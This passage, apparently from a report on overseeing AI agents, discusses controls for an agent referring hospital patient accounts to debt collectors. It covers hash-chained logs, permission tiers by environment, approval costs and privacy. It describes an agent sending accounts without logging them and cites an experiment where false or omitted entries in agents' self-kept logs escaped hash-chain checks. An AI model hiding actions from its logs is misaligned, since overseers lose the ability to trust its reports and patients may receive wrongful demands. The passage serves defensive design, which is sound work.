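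The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent found a way to send 50 extra accounts without logging them, all three hashes would still match. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs that agents' software kept of its own activity. Hash chaining detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

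The hospital therefore needs a second record that the agent does not write, such as the collector's receipts. Staff should check each record against the other. An account that appears only in the receipts suggests an unrecorded transfer, and one that appears only in the hospital's log suggests a failed transfer or a false entry. The law may not require any of this. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the EU AI Act's logging article does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

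### Permissions that depend on the environment

The batch procedure controls one decision in detail. A broader method sets an agent's permissions according to the system it is working on. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes this for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. Developers build changes in a development system and test them in staging before applying them in production.

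| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews a proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

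The design also checks the details of each command. For example, an agent may ask to change how many copies of a program are running, but not to reduce the number to zero. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces this rule, and Kubernetes verifies it again in case the gateway is misconfigured. As with guarded commits, each approval covers one exact command and expires. The design also caps the number of changes in a given period and hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows how many accidents the design would prevent or how much it would slow the work.

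Sending accounts to a collector is a change in production, so these tiers would require the hospital's manager to approve it. The manager would still need the trial run, the exclusion rules and the sample to tell whether the list is correct. The batch procedure covers only referrals to collection, so it would not stop the agent from deleting accounts if its credential allowed that. The hospital therefore needs the tiers to limit what the agent can do in general, and the batch procedure for the referrals the tiers allow.

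The tiers also work only if the environments are truly separate. If the hospital's test system contains real addresses and has a working connection to the collector, an "automatic" change there can send demands to real patients.

### What these controls cost

Checking 300 high-risk accounts and a sample of 150 takes 75 hours at ten minutes each. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, that costs $4,500, compared with $88,000 for checking all 8,800. If the checks stop a faulty rule from wrongly referring 170 accounts, they cost about $26 per wrongful referral prevented. If only one list in ten contains such a fault, the figure rises to about $265, which is still small compared with a wrong demand for $3,000. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every such fault.

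The 30-day wait after the first batch matters little for debts that are already months old. But during an outage, waiting ten minutes for approval prolongs it by ten minutes, so it makes sense to let an agent make a few tested, easily reversible repairs without asking.

Sorting actions by risk does not always reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs using a system that classified actions by how reversible they were. It would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing, so adopting it might not relieve a hospital's tired reviewers. The reversibility system did cover more of the recorded attacks, but only because it treated website visits as a possible way to leak data.

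Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they collect patients' names, balances and insurance decisions in one place. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check a claim and limiting who can see them and for how long. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase the sensitive contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain still works. But once the hospital has erased the evidence, nobody can check whether the decision was right, so the hospital should keep it at least until the patient can no longer dispute the debt.

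False confidence is harder to plan for. A matching hash shows that the list is the one that was approved, but the list could still contain errors. Even if a perfect reviewer finds no errors in the sample of 150, up to about 2% of the lower-risk accounts could still be wrong. All four faulty n8n workflows contained an approval step, so a check that looked only for that step would have passed them.

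The hospital can reduce this risk by testing the controls with an invented patient. Staff should reject her referral and confirm that nothing reaches the collector, then approve it, confirm that it arrives and recall it. They should also restore a backup to a separate machine and time it. Repeating these tests whenever the hospital updates its agent software is sensible, since CrewAI stored every approval correctly even in the tests where half of the approved actions never ran.
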